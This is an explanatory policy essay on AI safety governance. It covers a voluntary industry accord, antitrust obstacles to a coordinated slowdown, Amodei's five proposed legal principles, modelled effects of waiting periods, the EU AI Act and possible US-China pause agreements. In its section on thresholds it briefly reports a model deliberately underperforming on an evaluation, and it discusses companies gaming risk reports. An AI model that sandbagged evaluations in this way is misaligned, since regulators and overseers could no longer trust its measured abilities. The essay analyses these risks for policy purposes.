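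Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, and that the head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, give it a narrow task and still claim to comply. American nuclear operators also inspected one another, but their system worked best once the government had shown that it would close a plant.

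The signatories accepted that it may make sense "to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president's leadership for the companies' acceptance of responsibility.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

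The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If they used those meetings to agree on a slower pace, they might violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal without looking at their effects, including those among competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

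The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pact to slow AI development could count as a limit on output. If a court decided that the pact did nothing but limit output, it would probably strike the pact down, even if the safety argument for it were compelling.

In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this kind. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to submit competitive bids, claiming that pressure to bid low would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. The rule makes sense because any cartel could claim to be protecting its customers. An agreement among leading AI companies to go slowly might also be, in effect, an agreement to stop competing for customers.

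According to Holland & Knight, companies would be in a better position if they invested jointly in safety research but each set its own development timeline. The agreements companies can most easily make therefore cover safety work and leave everyone free to speed up, and a race partly cancels the benefits of such agreements. Holland & Knight considers the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, an existing law, only partial protection for joint ventures.

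Governments could remove the obstacle by mediating between the companies or waiving the antitrust rules, as Amodei suggests. A waiver could cover a checkpoint like the one Holland & Knight describes, where a model that can break into software at a certain success rate must pass specified alignment tests before development continues. Congress could also impose the limit itself, so the companies would not need to make an agreement with one another.

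### Five principles for a law

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out in detail. They would apply only to frontier companies:

| Principle | What the law would require | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train or internally use a new frontier model, and report serious incidents | More safety work |
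| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block a release, training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk | More safety work, and delay for models that fail |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-like access | Verification of the other rules |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A company waits 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build the next ones, except in safety work | Slower development |
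| Pacing | Regulators block models above set capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match | Slower development when safety lags |

The second and fifth principles place the burden of proof differently. The second allows work to go ahead unless a regulator finds the risk unacceptable, while the fifth bars a developer from proceeding with a model above the threshold until its safety measures catch up, which is closer to the rule behind a safety case. Both principles cover training and internal use as well as release, so a company couldn't avoid them by keeping its best model to itself.

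Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He accepts that self-regulation is not enough, since one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone.

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees on these points but doubts that the first two principles would have "teeth". He can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework written for California's SB 53 and another that it treats as the real one. Major developers already test their models before release, so a duty to test changes little unless somebody can act on a bad result. The regulators' power to block a model is therefore the most important part of the second principle, and its value depends on how readily they would use it.

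### What a speed limit would gain

The fourth principle is the most specific limit on speed that the head of a leading AI company has proposed. Amodei distinguishes AI that helps with research from full recursive self-improvement, where an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. He thinks current models can't yet build their successors this way but may be able to soon. He compares the waiting period to "a control rod", which operators lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the reaction.

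Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested a waiting period in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself would delay it by 37 days. The gain is small because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

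An example with invented figures shows how the waits add up. Suppose each new model lets a company do research 1.5 times as fast as the last. During a 60-day wait, the company does as much research with the old model as it could have done in 40 days with the new one, so it loses 20 days. Over six generations, it would lose about 120 days.

Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If the time gained kept growing with longer waits at the rate between their two results, a 90-day wait would gain about six months. To gain a full year, companies would have to wait about half a year after every new model.

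Any rule on AI assistance would also have a limited effect. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, even a complete ban on that help would cut the pace of progress by only about half. A ban would slow progress more as AI took over more of the research.

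Four months is still worth having. A safeguard that halved the hazard rate would gain about as much if the rate doubled every four months. The exception for safety work may be worth more than the delay itself. If a new model arrives every four months, safety researchers would have the best one to themselves for about half of that time, so they would get more done before the next step in capability.

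That advantage depends on keeping safety work separate from capability work. The Tech Trenches blogger points out that Anthropic draws this line for itself. The distinction is often unclear, because a model that gets better at finding mistakes in another model's code can help both to supervise the next model and to train it. If a company is allowed to call such work safety research, most of the waiting period could disappear. An evaluator or regulator would have to decide the unclear cases.

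### Thresholds that nobody has set

The fifth principle could cause a much longer delay, since a model might have to wait years for the safety research it needs. Amodei prefers this principle to a limit on computing power, but he leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency.

That agency would need to measure how dangerous a model's abilities are and how much its safeguards have improved, then decide whether the improvement is enough. Nobody can yet do this reliably. A model that underperformed on purpose, as Astra did when OpenAI told it to, could score below a legal threshold that its real abilities exceed. The agency could also set the threshold too high and let a dangerous model through, or set it too low, hold up harmless models and probably lose political support.

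The complaint applies to pacing in general. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that nobody knows what pacing means or how to implement it. He expects governments to try it anyway after some alarming incident or burst of progress, and fears they will adopt a flawed version because nobody has prepared a better one. If he is right, imperfect measurements are a reason to start designing the rules early enough to test and revise them.

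Simple rules avoid part of the problem. Anyone can count 60 days, and an evaluator can check who used a model during that time. But the law would still have to define a "much more capable" model, or a company could avoid the wait by making ten small improvements instead of one large one. One remedy is to compare each version with the last one that completed its waiting period.

### The law so far

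No federal law contained these limits at the end of November 2026. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation had largely stalled under Republicans, who followed Trump in opposing it. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Even a quick agreement would come several months after Amodei's first essay, close to the start of the 6-to-12-month window he had warned about.

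States can move sooner. Illinois's SB 315 contains audit duties for AI developers, which would add to their safety work without limiting their speed.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

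A company that wants European customers, wherever it is based, therefore has a reason to do the required safety work. But the Act mainly governs models that companies offer on the European market. It restricts much less what an American company does with a model it uses only for its own research, and such a model may matter most during the transition period.

### The United States and China

Trump refuses to slow AI development because he thinks China would take the lead. That concern is reasonable if the slowdown applies only to American companies.

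The strength of this argument depends on how long the delay is. If American companies are more than four months ahead, they could observe a 60-day waiting period and still arrive first. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. To protect that lead, he would combine the domestic rules with export controls on advanced chips and limits on China's remote use of foreign data centres. He opposes a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

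These controls make his third step harder. Beijing has rejected the calls for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic. In its view, the Americans are proposing a slower race while they are ahead and trying to deny China the chips it needs to catch up. Export controls may let the United States delay for a few months, but they also give China a reason to refuse the cooperation needed for a delay of many years.

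In September 2026 the White House announced a smaller agreement between the two governments, a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, but a warning from one could help the other prevent a similar accident. Using it also requires little trust between them.

### A ten-year delay

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project imagines a far more ambitious agreement between the two governments. The agreement's ten-year delay is about thirty times as long as the delay Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait.

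Neither government would probably keep to such a limit for ten years unless it could check that the other was doing the same. Chips are the easiest thing to check, because a few factories make the most advanced ones and a large training run needs many thousands of them, along with enough electricity for a town. A country could still hide some, so inspectors have to know how many hidden chips would be too many.

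In the AI Futures Project's example, the last stretch takes 18 months at full speed. If progress were proportional to computing power, a secret project with 15 percent as much computing power would take roughly ten years. Inspectors could therefore miss a fair number of chips without letting either side win secretly during the agreement.

Better algorithms would make inspectors' job much harder. If researchers doubled what each chip could do every two years, a secret project would need less than 2 percent of the computing power to finish within the same ten years. For an agreement to last, inspectors would have to find nearly every chip, or the agreement would have to restrict research on algorithms as well. Research is much harder to inspect than chips, because a few people can do much of it on ordinary computers. Restricting it would also mean telling scientists what they may study and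 publish, which many people would oppose even if they wanted the delay.

The length of the delay also raises objections. Leicht thinks halting AI progress and resuming it later in a worse position would be a blunder. This could happen if the agreement broke down in its fifth year, when both countries might have large stocks of unused chips and strong reasons to hurry. About 620 million people would also die during the ten years at today's death rate, and by Bostrom's argument, the deaths superintelligence could have prevented count against the delay.

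Supporters can answer that a catastrophe would kill far more people, and that reaching very low risk may take many years, as Lifland argues. An agreement could reduce the danger of a sudden breakdown by setting out how development would resume, with slow increases in computing power and a safety case before each increase. Negotiators would need to settle those terms at the start, while both governments still wanted the agreement to work.
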